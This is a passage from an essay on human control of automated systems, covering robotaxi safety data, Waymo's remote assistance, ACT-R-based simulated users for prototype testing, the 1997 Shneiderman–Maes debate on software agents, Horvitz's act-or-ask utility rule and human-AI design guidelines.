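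Shneiderman's main evidence that car automation had gone wrong is a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Joshua Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed, when a lorry turned across the road. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), killing him. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

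This finding supports Shneiderman on level 2 automation, where a person has to watch a machine that rarely needs help. In the essay, he weakens the point by calling the car "self-driving", but Autopilot was a driver assistance system, and Tesla told drivers to stay attentive.

The same problem led Google's engineers to the opposite conclusion. Around 2012 the company lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, and cameras recorded some employees using their phones, putting on make-up or, in one case, sleeping. Google then switched to developing a car that did not need a person to take over. That project became Waymo, now the largest driverless taxi company in the United States.

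### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's cars operate at level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat. In September, Waymo (2026) reported its safety record over about 270 million driverless miles (435 million km). According to Waymo, its cars had driven 220 million of these miles by the end of March, with 81 million in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta.

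Several analyses compare these cars with human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles by Waymo's own researchers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent study in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS study's main result, 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo (2026) published an update in June, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the September update.

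| Analysis | Driverless miles | What it counts | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study, 2025 | 56 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes | 68% fewer |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 220 million | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | 94% fewer |
| Slashdot, September 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |

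According to the September figure, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have been over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, average drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. For the most serious crashes, the June figures imply that Waymo had about 3 where people would have had about 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

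The data are weaker evidence about deaths. The American rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected if average drivers covered Waymo's whole distance. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are cautious about such rare crashes, and that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. For comparison, Waymo uses human crash rates on ordinary streets rather than motorways. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, describes an improving record with caveats.

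Results may vary between cities too. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points out that the IIHS result was different in Austin. Only 7% of the miles to the end of March were driven there, so a poor record in Austin would barely affect the national average.

Shneiderman wanted people to drive cars with good collision avoidance, so a fair test of his proposal would compare driverless cars with human-driven cars that have it. An average that includes drivers of 15-year-old cars is too easy to beat. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, came closer to a fair test in a 2024 study of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, many of which have such safety features. The study included only two injury claims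 against Waymo, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference was nearly as large for newer cars.

On mapped city streets, driverless cars have fewer crashes than people driving cars with modern equipment. This is strong evidence against Shneiderman's expectation that safe self-driving would require better controls for the people in the car.

### What remote staff can do

Waymo's cars do have people to call on. In a 2024 post about its "fleet response" team, the company explained what happens when a car meets something confusing, such as cones that seem to block every lane:

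1. The car sends a question to a member of staff, along with live camera views and a map of what it has detected.
2. The person answers, marks a lane as closed or proposes a path.
3. The car treats the answer as advice and makes its own decision about whether and how to proceed.

In normal service, remote staff do not steer or brake, and they could not prevent most crashes if they did. At 35 mph (56 km/h), a car covers about 31 metres in two seconds, roughly the time a person needs to notice a hazard and react, and any connection delay adds to that. Other staff can talk to passengers, and a local team can collect a stranded car. Passengers choose the destination and can change it during the ride. They can also ask the car to pull over, but the car's software determines where it is safe to do so.

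A power cut that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how the cars depend on this help. Waymo said that its cars handled more than 7,000 dark junctions that day as four-way stops, but that they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that this was right. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars stood still at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended the service.

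When the cars failed, they stopped. This is inconvenient and can block a fire engine, but it is much safer than driving on blindly. Waymo then announced a software change to let cars pass more decisively through junctions where the traffic lights are out, so that they would need less of the human help that had been in short supply.

Waymo's staff work for one company and mainly handle one car's request for help at a time, whereas the regional centres Shneiderman imagined would manage everyone's traffic.

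### Has human control gone or moved?

Shneiderman wrote in 2021 that adequate safety in self-driving cars would require interfaces that enable "meaningful human control". Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, even though passengers have almost no control over the driving and remote staff are too slow to prevent a collision. This can look like a refutation of the whole demand for human control. Shneiderman can reply that he always allowed less supervision for proven designs, and that he wanted cars to become as safe as lifts. But this reply treats human control as a safety measure for unproven machines that engineers can remove once a machine has been shown to be safe.

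Alternatively, people may still have control but exercise it from outside the vehicle. Waymo decides which streets its cars use, how cautiously they drive and when to take them off the road, and it can change the behaviour of the whole fleet with one update. Regulators can stop a company from operating altogether. In October 2023 another driver's car threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors later closed the taxi business.

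In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman predicts "less need for driver control" and more supervision from regional centres, so even in his preferred future people outside the car would have much of the control. This also fits his argument about responsibility. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice to the company instead.

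This account describes robotaxis accurately, but it can make Shneiderman's demand for human control too easy to meet. Every machine has a manufacturer and most have a regulator, so even the 737 MAX would count as being under human control. Control by a company or a regulator should count only if it changes what the machines do soon enough to matter.

In Austin, people controlled how Waymo's driverless cars operated, but the school district, which had most reason to worry about the children, could only ask for changes. American drivers must stop when a school bus displays its stop sign, and the district recorded about 20 occasions in the autumn of 2025 when Waymo's cars drove past one. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district reported further cases. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling, and Waymo refused. A federal investigation was under way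 by then, and Waymo issued a recall in December.

Better evidence could settle how much these distant forms of control contribute. For software updates and recalls, this would mean measuring illegal passes per million miles before and after each one, and the time from the first report to a working repair. If faults persist after the company and the regulator have acted, their control is weaker than it looks. Removing a fault from the whole fleet within days, however, would show a kind of control that driving schools don't have over their former pupils.

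To test what remote staff contribute, engineers could withhold their advice on a closed track and see whether the cars crash more often or only wait longer. The San Francisco power cut suggests that the cars mostly wait, which would mean that staff do more to keep traffic moving than to keep people safe. Crash records alone cannot confirm this. If staff advised the cars on 1% of their miles, that would be about 2.7 million miles, with about two injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, too few to show whether the advice helped. Researchers would also need records of near misses and of every request for advice that the cars sent. Waymo has those records, but the federal reporting rules for driverless cars cover only crashes.

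## Simulated users for testing industrial prototypes

The third project that Wallach and colleagues describe reverses the Wizard-of-Oz study by using software to simulate a person trying out a new interface. The tool, Antetype-PM, predicts how long people will take to do a task and how much faster they will become with practice. It extends Antetype, Ergosign's program for designing clickable prototypes.

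The developers' first example was the control screen for a machine that rivets aircraft. An outside company had designed the screen, and it had to be quick to use and hard to get wrong. Testing a design of this kind takes six steps:

1. The designer builds a clickable prototype and marks which objects on the screen the simulated user can perceive.
2. The designer performs the task once while the tool records each action.
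3. If an action depends on a condition, the designer adds an instruction. A recording of somebody ticking a box cannot show whether they would have left it alone had it been ticked already.
4. The tool turns the recording and the instructions into a cognitive model, a program that imitates human perception, memory and movement.
5. The model operates the prototype as many times as the designer asks. The designer can watch coloured circles that mark its attention and eye movements, or run it faster with no display.
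6. The tool reports how long each run took, and the designer revises the prototype and runs the model again.

Moving or resizing a button does not usually require a new demonstration, so a designer can compare several layouts quickly.

The developers had good reasons to want predicted times. People in a usability test are still learning the new interface, and they may need far more practice to reach routine speed than the test allows. They also know somebody is recording them, so they tend to be careful rather than fast. Many testers ask them to think aloud, which slows them down further.

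### ACT-R, the theory behind the simulated user

Antetype-PM runs on ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory of human cognition that the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed over several decades and wrote as a computer program. Prezenski, Bruechner and Russwinkel (2017) describe its main parts in *Predictive Cognitive Modelling of Applications*: a visual module for looking, a motor module for actions such as pressing keys, a declarative memory for facts, and a working memory for whatever the person is currently putting together. Each module exchanges information with the rest of the system through a buffer.

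Production rules coordinate the modules. Each rule has an "if" part, which refers to the contents of the buffers, and a "then" part, which changes them. For example, if the goal is to start the machine and the eyes are on the Start button, then a rule might move the cursor there. ACT-R applies one rule at a time, and by default each takes 50 milliseconds. The modules can work in parallel, so the hand can move while memory is still searching for a fact.

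Whether memory finds a fact, and how fast, depends on the fact's activation:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

B_i is higher for facts that the person has used often or recently. The sum adds help from the current situation, where W_j is the attention given to item j and S_ji is the strength of its association with fact i. The formula for B_i is

B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^(−d))

where t_k is the number of seconds since the fact's k-th use, and d is the rate of forgetting, usually 0.5. The time needed to retrieve the fact is

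T_i = F e^(−A_i)

where F is a scaling constant. Activation also varies at random, and retrieval fails when it falls below a threshold τ. The chance of success is therefore

P_i = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A_i)/s))

where s is the amount of random variation.

Suppose a machine operator has to remember the program number for a certain rivet, and nothing on the screen helps. The table uses the illustrative values F = 0.2 seconds, τ = −2 and s = 0.4.

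| When the operator last used the number | Activation | Chance of recalling it | Time to recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds ago | −2.30 | 32% | 2.00 s |
| 100 and 25 seconds ago | −1.20 | 88% | 0.67 s |
| 100, 25 and 16 seconds ago | −0.60 | 97% | 0.36 s |

The second use saves 1.33 seconds and the third only another 0.31. Real learning curves also show large gains at first and small ones later.

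For pointing, ACT-R uses a version of Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who published it in 1954:

T = b log₂(D/W + 0.5)

D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and b defaults to 0.1 seconds for a mouse. Doubling the distance to a far-off button adds about 0.1 seconds, and doubling the button's width saves about as much.

### A short task worked out by hand

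Designers could predict task times long before they had tools like this. In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the Keystroke-Level Model, which assigns a standard time to each keypress and mouse movement and adds 1.35 seconds wherever a practised user has to stop and think. In *Predictive Human Performance Modeling Made Easy* (2004), John, Prevas and colleagues combined the model with the cognitive architecture ACT-R. They split the 1.35 seconds into 1.2 for thinking and 0.15 for looking, and used Fitts's law to calculate pointing times instead of assuming the standard 1.1 seconds.

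With these values, one can calculate how long the riveting operator would take to click a program button and then Start. The calculation uses invented distances, allows 0.2 seconds for each click, and leaves out small delays such as preparing a movement.

| | Program button (375 pixels away, 50 wide) | Start button (620 pixels away, 40 wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 1.20 s | 1.20 s |
| Look | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
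| Point | 0.1 × log₂ 8 = 0.30 s | 0.1 × log₂ 16 = 0.40 s |
| Click | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 1.85 s | 1.95 s |

The whole task takes 3.8 seconds. Moving the Start button to within 140 pixels of the program button would cut the time needed to point to it to 0.2 seconds and the total to 3.6. Removing the need for a Start button would save 1.95 seconds, so a designer who wants to make the task faster should look for unnecessary steps before rearranging the screen.

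Thinking accounts for 2.4 of the 3.8 seconds and is the least well-supported part of the estimate. The allowance for a button is 1.2 seconds whether its label is "Start" or an abbreviation that half the operators have to work out.

### CogTool

The software John and colleagues built became known as CogTool. A designer mocked up an interface as web pages and demonstrated a task on them, and the software worked out where to insert pauses for thought. John and colleagues tested it against an earlier experiment by Jakob Nielsen and Victoria Phillips, in which 20 people looked up telephone numbers in a database. In one design, people typed the number into a dialog box, and in the other they pointed at a number already on the screen to open a pop-up menu.

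| Task | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog box, one number | 15.4 s | 15.6 s |
| Dialog box, two numbers | 25.5 s | 25.6 s |
| Pop-up menu, one number | 4.3 s | 3.5 s |
| Pop-up menu, two numbers | 6.5 s | 6.2 s |

The predictions were off by 6% on average. Students who had modelled the same tasks by hand were off by 32% and took 108 minutes, not counting their lectures. A web developer with no knowledge of cognitive modelling needed 25 minutes with the new software, which included learning it but not building the mock-up. Her predictions were identical to an expert's because both had demonstrated the same actions.

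This is a good result on a small test. John and colleagues had to make one adjustment by hand, because ACT-R returned the simulated finger to the middle row of the keyboard after every keypress, which made typing far too slow. They replaced some digits with letters that were easier to reach. The two designs also differed so much in speed that it would have been obvious without a model which was faster.

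Models should be more useful when the difference between two designs is small, since measuring a small difference takes many people. In Nielsen and Phillips's data, times varied between people by roughly 20% of the average. With that variation, a study in which different people tested each design would need about 250 people per design to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference. A simulation doesn't need a large sample. Its estimates can easily be wrong by 5%, but when two designs share most of their steps, much of the error is the same for both and cancels out.

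The best-known success of this kind came around 1990 at the American telephone company NYNEX, which was considering new workstations for its operators and expected the change to save time. Models built from keystroke-level actions predicted that the new workstations would be slower, and a four-month trial with 72,450 calls confirmed this. The difference was less than a second per call, but it would have cost almost $2 million a year. The new design removed some keystrokes, but mostly ones that operators made while waiting for the caller anyway.

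CogTool models a practised user who makes no mistakes, and it represents thought as a pause of fixed length. It therefore cannot predict how people improve, which depends on memory. Designers also had to rebuild or import their prototypes to use it, and its last stable release was in December 2013. The developers of Antetype-PM wanted a tool that would model learning and run inside the program designers already used to draw their screens.

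### From riveting machines to control rooms

To test Antetype-PM, its developers asked 15 people to practise a task once on the riveting-machine prototype and then do it 14 times. A designer demonstrated the task to the tool, which then also did it 14 times. The developers left every ACT-R setting at its default and did not tune the model to the results. This was the right choice because a designer with a new product would have no results to tune it to.

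The model was clearly slower than the people, but its learning curve had a similar shape, with an r² of 0.97. (An r² of 1 means that a straight-line formula would convert the model's times into the people's times exactly.) The developers called these first results encouraging. Wallach, Fackert and Albach presented the approach in 2019 as "predictive prototyping", and by 2021 Wallach and colleagues were describing the predictions as successful.

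An r² of 0.97 supports the model less than it seems to, because a model that took exactly twice as long as people on every run would have an r² of 1. Almost any two curves that fall steeply and then level off will also have a high r². Suppose one learner's time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, and another's is inversely proportional to the number of runs. By the 14th run, the first learner needs 27% of the original time and the second only 7%, yet the r² between their curves is 0.97.

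The test also covered only one design. Such a tool is mainly useful for choosing between designs, so a better test would rank several versions of a screen by predicted time and check whether people's times give the same order. The participants were experienced computer users with an average age of 28, not the factory workers who would operate the machine.

Other groups have had similar results with phones. In *Model-based Evaluation of Cell Phone Menu Interaction*, St. Amant, Horton and Ritter found that both an ACT-R model and a simpler one gave very good predictions on five menu tasks. In *Towards a General Model of Repeated App Usage*, Prezenski and Russwinkel modelled people searching for items in a shopping app and a property app. Their simulated user reads each category in turn and checks its memory for a link between that word and the target item. It then stores the route, which makes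 the next search faster until an update moves things around.

In four studies with 10 to 17 people each, the r² was between 0.80 and 1.00, and the typical error was between 0.01 and 1.7 seconds. Each study compared only four average times, two from before the app changed and two from after. An error of 0.01 seconds is smaller than the expected difference between two groups of 12 people, so luck or tuning must have contributed to the closest match.

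A more demanding test comes from nuclear power. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, predict how long people take to check readings on the screens of a simulated digital control room. Operators may have limited time to act in an emergency, so a slow interface is a safety problem. Their model adds up times for seeing, thinking, moving and interacting, and uses three measurements of the screen:

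- the target's prominence, which is 1 divided by the number of visible elements;
- the share of pairs of elements with confusingly similar names;
- the distance the cursor has to travel, as a share of the longest possible distance.

Unlike the developers of Antetype-PM, Xiao and colleagues fitted the model to data, with separate settings for students and experienced operators. On data not used for fitting, its predictions were off by 3.17 seconds on average. They had a correlation of 0.664 with the real times, so the model accounts for about 44% of the variation. This is accurate enough to find the slowest screens in a control room, but probably not to show that an operator will finish in time.

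### Emulation inside a product

Wallach and colleagues present the tool as combining Shneiderman's emulation and application goals, which they call AI science and AI engineering. This description is fair, since ACT-R began as an attempt to reproduce the human mind and Antetype-PM uses it in a practical product for designers.

Shneiderman considers it an error to apply the emulation goal to product design. Antetype-PM is a counterexample if that claim is taken literally, because it works only to the extent that its simulated user behaves like a person. The simulated user has to copy human weaknesses in particular, since one that remembered everything and moved instantly would not help the designer predict how people would use the prototype.

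Shneiderman's more specific advice still holds. He objects to machines that pose as people in front of their users, but a designer running Antetype-PM knows that the simulated user is a program. The designer chooses the task, watches the run and decides what to do about the result, which fits Shneiderman's description of a supertool. John and colleagues also list his textbook among those that cover the Keystroke-Level Model and related methods, so he has little ground to object to the method itself.

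Simulating users is harder to reconcile with Shneiderman's demand that designers go out and observe people, since it lets them test a design without doing so. Wallach and colleagues say the tool gives performance figures "without the need to conduct effortful user studies", yet in the same abstract they call ethnographic research indispensable in the hospital project. In their earlier account of Antetype-PM, however, the developers called testing with people irreplaceable.

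The two positions are compatible if simulated users replace real ones only for measuring the speed of routine tasks. The international standard for usability covers effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Of these, Antetype-PM predicts only efficiency, though it also predicts how fast people learn. A simulated doctor could have shown how quickly patient data can be typed into the fluid-therapy software, but Ergosign had to visit the hospitals to find out that one of them kept its records on paper.

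### What a predicted time leaves out

The designer specifies the task and how to do it, and the model reproduces those steps. On a mailing list for information architects, Pautz (2007), in *The CogTool Project*, objected that such tools do not reveal how users will behave: "If you tell it actions, it will tell you ideal task time." He thought them useful for showing managers that a product could be faster, but largely irrelevant to improving it. That goes too far, since the NYNEX models showed why the new workstation was slow. But he is right that a model cannot reveal that people want to do something the designer never thought of.

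Simulated users that predict times but not errors have a serious limitation in industry. A wrong rivet in an aircraft matters more than a few lost seconds, and the fastest layout may put two dangerous buttons side by side. Work on predicting errors with Antetype-PM had only begun when the riveting test was published. Xiao and colleagues built their model from successful attempts only, so its predicted times apply to people who get the answer right. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds shows the danger of designing for users who understand the problem at once.

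The models also contain little information about what words mean. For the shopping app, the researchers had to enter by hand that alcohol-free beer belongs under "beer" and that beer belongs in a bottle shop. Prezenski and colleagues proposed extracting these links automatically from the app's menus. That would save work, but it would also give the simulated user the designer's categories. Designers need to know if real shoppers might look for alcohol-free beer among the soft drinks instead.

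Building a model by hand forces designers to think hard about what a user has to know at each step. John and colleagues worried that their own software, which builds the model for designers, might remove that benefit.

Managers can also turn a predicted time into a target. Employers have timed workers' movements with stopwatches since the late nineteenth century, and if a task is predicted to take 3.8 seconds, a manager can ask why an operator needs five. Managers can use the same prediction to justify improving the screen or speeding up the work, and operators may have no say in that decision.

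### Language models as test users

Large language models can fill one of these gaps. They have learned how people use words, so they can respond to a confusing label without a hand-made list of associations. They can also operate a website and then answer questions about it.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better test user. An AI system that can complete a day's programming without help is unlikely to have trouble finding a menu item. To simulate a beginner, it has to make the mistakes a beginner would make, but developers train models to avoid mistakes. ACT-R has an advantage here because its rates of forgetting and hand movement times are based on experiments with people.

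*Predictive Prototyping* (2026), which has the same name as the German project but uses a different method, tested whether ChatGPT could replace building a physical prototype. The researchers gave ChatGPT sketches of design concepts and compared its predictions with the results of real prototypes. ChatGPT predicted cost and performance more accurately than human evaluators did. The human evaluators were slightly better at predicting usability problems, probably because they had industry experience. ChatGPT named a broader range of problems but was less precise about the ones that occurred.

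The pattern makes sense because costs and performance depend on materials and physics, which are much better documented than how an object feels in the hand. In this study, though, ChatGPT acted as an expert reviewer, not as a user. A designer could reasonably treat its list of usability problems as things to check with people.

To test whether a language model can stand in for users, researchers would have to give the same clickable prototype to the model and to a group of people, and compare where they go wrong. Across repeated runs, the model would have to make people's unusual mistakes as well as their typical ones, because usability tests are partly meant to find behaviour that nobody expected.

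### Contact with users

Companies that have little contact with users lose less of it when they test with simulated ones, and a company can build prototypes without showing them to users. In *The State of Prototyping Practice in the Industrial Setting*, Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2019) found that companies widely accept prototyping but often misunderstand it and face barriers to doing it well. Prototyping tools produce impressive pictures of a product early on, and adding a simulated task time given to three digits could make an untested idea look even more finished.

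In *From Participation to Extraction*, Csűrös and Schneider (2024) see a conflict between predicting users and designing "by, for, and with people". They criticise Google and Facebook, which predict behaviour from data they collect about their users on a huge scale. Antetype-PM collects no data from the people it imitates, so the criticism of surveillance does not apply to it. The criticism about participation still applies, because when a program predicts a riveter's movements, the riveter has no opportunity to tell the designer that the screen is in the wrong place.

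Simulated users help a company that would otherwise test nothing, since they will at least expose a task with too many steps. A company that already watches operators at work could use the simulations to free time for more visits, or as an excuse to stop visiting. Its design team could check which is happening by recording the hours its members spend with users before and after they adopt the tool.

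## Software agents: from the 1997 debate to agents that write code

Unlike the simulated user in Antetype-PM, which repeats steps that a designer has demonstrated, a software agent chooses its own steps and carries them out on real files, accounts and websites. Shneiderman argued against such software more than twenty years before his papers on human-centred AI. In 1997 he debated it at two conferences with Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. The magazine *Interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

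### Shneiderman against Maes

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, the point-and-drag style of interface he had named in 1982 and later built his six rules on. People should see the result of each action within about a tenth of a second. His first example, FilmFinder, shows 1,500 films as coloured dots, with the year along the bottom and popularity up the side. Users drag a slider to remove films that are too long, or press a button to keep only dramas. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear. People can explore the collection without knowing what to ask for and reverse any step by moving the slider back.

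His better example came from Maryland's juvenile justice department. A plot showed 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days staff took to decide on a treatment plan, which was supposed to take at most 25. Many decisions were late, but the plot also showed odd lines of dots that the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county whom police had brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate such discoveries. An AI system could now find a cluster like that without being told what to look for, so the example no longer shows something machines can't do.

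Maes thought people had too much to keep track of. A software agent, in her definition, knows one user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. Twenty years earlier, she said, a computer typically had one user, who had put every file where it was. By 1997 people faced the web, which nobody had organised and was constantly changing, and many of them had no training. She expected that they would have to delegate some tasks to agents, just as a person with too much work has to delegate some of it.

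Her group had built several agents. Letizia read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out pages that matched the user's interests. In Kasbah, a marketplace for second-hand books and music, a seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months. The agent then haggled with buyers or their agents.

Maes answered six objections in the course of the debate.

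| Objection | Maes's reply |
|---|---|
| A good visual interface does the job better | Agents need good interfaces too, but people don't want to do some jobs at all. She would not repair her car's engine even with a perfect interface for it. |
| Agents make people ignorant | This is partly true, but it does no harm as long as an agent is always available. She would rather learn about other things than cars. |
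| Using an agent means giving up all control | People give up control over the details, as they do with a mechanic. They must be able to bypass the agent and must never feel out of control. |
| Agents pretend to be people | Most do not, and the most successful ones are almost invisible. |
| Agents make mistakes | She worked on tasks where mistakes cost little, such as suggesting a web page. |
| Agents weaken responsibility | People should take responsibility for agents that run on their behalf, as they should for any software. |

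Maes's comparison with a mechanic is weaker than it looks, because drivers can tell whether the car starts, while someone who can't read code can't tell whether an agent's program has a security hole. A garage is also liable if it ruins the brakes, but an agent is not liable for the code it writes. Her answer about ignorance is also incomplete, because someone who delegates a job and then has to check the result still needs some of the skill. Her reply about mistakes was sound for Letizia, but people now use agents for work in which a mistake can be very expensive.

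By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a lot. Maes said agents complement direct manipulation, and imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He accepted adaptation that users don't see, like the automatic adjustments in a car engine, as long as the part they do see stays predictable. Maes attributed much of their disagreement to their choice of problems, since Shneiderman studied trained professionals with orderly data and she studied occasional users of a disorderly web.

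They still disagreed about who should take the initiative and about the word "agent". Shneiderman thought the term led designers to neglect the interface and suggested to the public that computers were responsible for their own failures. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervising agents as a topic, a complaint that looks justified today.

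An accident at the second debate illustrated his point. A colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most came out blurred because the colleague did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no feedback.

Neither Shneiderman nor Maes was quite right about how people would cope with the web over the next two decades. People mostly used search engines, which act only on request, as Shneiderman wanted, but rank pages with algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. Maes's company Firefly recommended films and music by comparing people's tastes, a method that shops and streaming services later made routine. Giving software a whole task and leaving it to work unattended became common only with language models.

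### Horvitz's rule: act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed combining the two camps' methods, and he built a program called LookOut to show how. When a user of Microsoft's Outlook opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week.

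The choice depends on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each is. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Acting is better than waiting when

p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, unwanted) > p·u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(wait, unwanted)

Let B be the gain from acting when the user wants the service, and C the loss from acting when they do not:

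B = u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted)

C = u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)

Collecting the terms gives pB > (1 − p)C. If B and C are both positive, the program should act when

p > p* = C / (B + C)

If an unwanted action does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should therefore act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 4/5. Asking the user adds a third option, and the same formula gives the threshold between any two neighbouring options. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

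| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the program cannot ask, B is 0.5 and C is 0.8, so it should act when the probability is above 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. If it can ask, asking is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 0.2/(0.4 + 0.2), or 33%, and acting is better than asking when it is above 0.6/(0.1 + 0.6), or 86%. At a probability of 60%, asking has an expected utility of 0.86, doing nothing 0.70 and acting 0.68.

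The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is more disruptive, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help does more harm. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time before being offered help with a longer message, so LookOut waited longer in those cases.

Horvitz's rule supports Shneiderman's insistence on reversible actions, because an agent can ask far fewer questions when its mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose that answering a question takes a programmer 10 seconds and that the answer is always right. If a mistaken edit takes a minute to undo, the agent should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 10/60, or about 17%. If a mistaken deletion takes eight hours to repair, it should ask whenever the chance is above 10/28,800, or about 0.03%.

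The rule works only as well as the numbers someone chooses for it. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds, but many people never change a default, so the software company often decides how much interruption is acceptable. Shneiderman could also object that the program is hard to predict. Two similar emails can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and the user sees only that LookOut acted on one and not the other. Horvitz reduced this problem by keeping an icon on the screen that users could always use to start the service.

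### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) condensed 168 recommendations from research, industry and the press into 18 guidelines. Horvitz was a co-author, and eight of the guidelines correspond to his 1999 principles.

| Stage | What designers should do |
|---|---|
| At first | Make clear what the system can do and how well it does it |
| During use | Choose a suitable moment to act; show information relevant to the task; respect social norms; avoid reinforcing social biases |
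| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call up, to dismiss and to correct; do less or ask when in doubt; explain why it did what it did |
| Over time | Remember recent exchanges; learn from behaviour; change cautiously; invite specific feedback; show how the user's actions will affect the system; provide overall settings; announce changes |

Shneiderman's six interface rules assume that the user starts every action, whereas Microsoft's guidelines allow for a system that will sometimes act unprompted and sometimes guess wrongly, so five of them cover what happens when the system is wrong. While drafting the guidelines, Microsoft's team dropped "build trust" because it was too vague to design for. It also dropped a rule that a chatbot should make clear that it is not human, which the team considered too specific but Shneiderman would probably have kept.

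Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for the guidelines in 20 popular products, including email, navigation and voice assistants. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. The guideline on explaining the system's behaviour was among those broken most often. These counts were good evidence that the guidelines apply to many products, but not that following them helps users.

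A later test came closer to that question. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) describes 18 experiments, one per guideline, in which 1,043 people read about a product that followed the guideline and another that broke it. In the 16 experiments that worked as planned, people generally judged the product that followed the guideline more useful. But they were judging short written descriptions, and a product that sounds useful may not make its users faster or more accurate.

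Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for designers, recommends studying examples in an online library and then using a workbook to decide which guidelines to apply. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers and product managers from 14 organisations about a similar guidebook from Google, to see how teams use such material. Sixteen worked at Google, and some of the researchers had helped to write its guidance, though they did not conduct the interviews.

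People used the guidebook to design features, teach colleagues, agree on vocabulary and win arguments. One product manager said that a recommendation carried more weight when it came from a published principle rather than personal taste. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own versions, usually because they wanted examples from their own field.

The guidebook was less helpful for deciding what to build. On one search product, data scientists were trying to predict when the last relevant result had loaded. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results. Some designers could not raise such questions because managers had already decided that the product would use machine learning. Most teams discovered serious problems during testing or after launch, and several did not know how to measure whether the guidance had helped.

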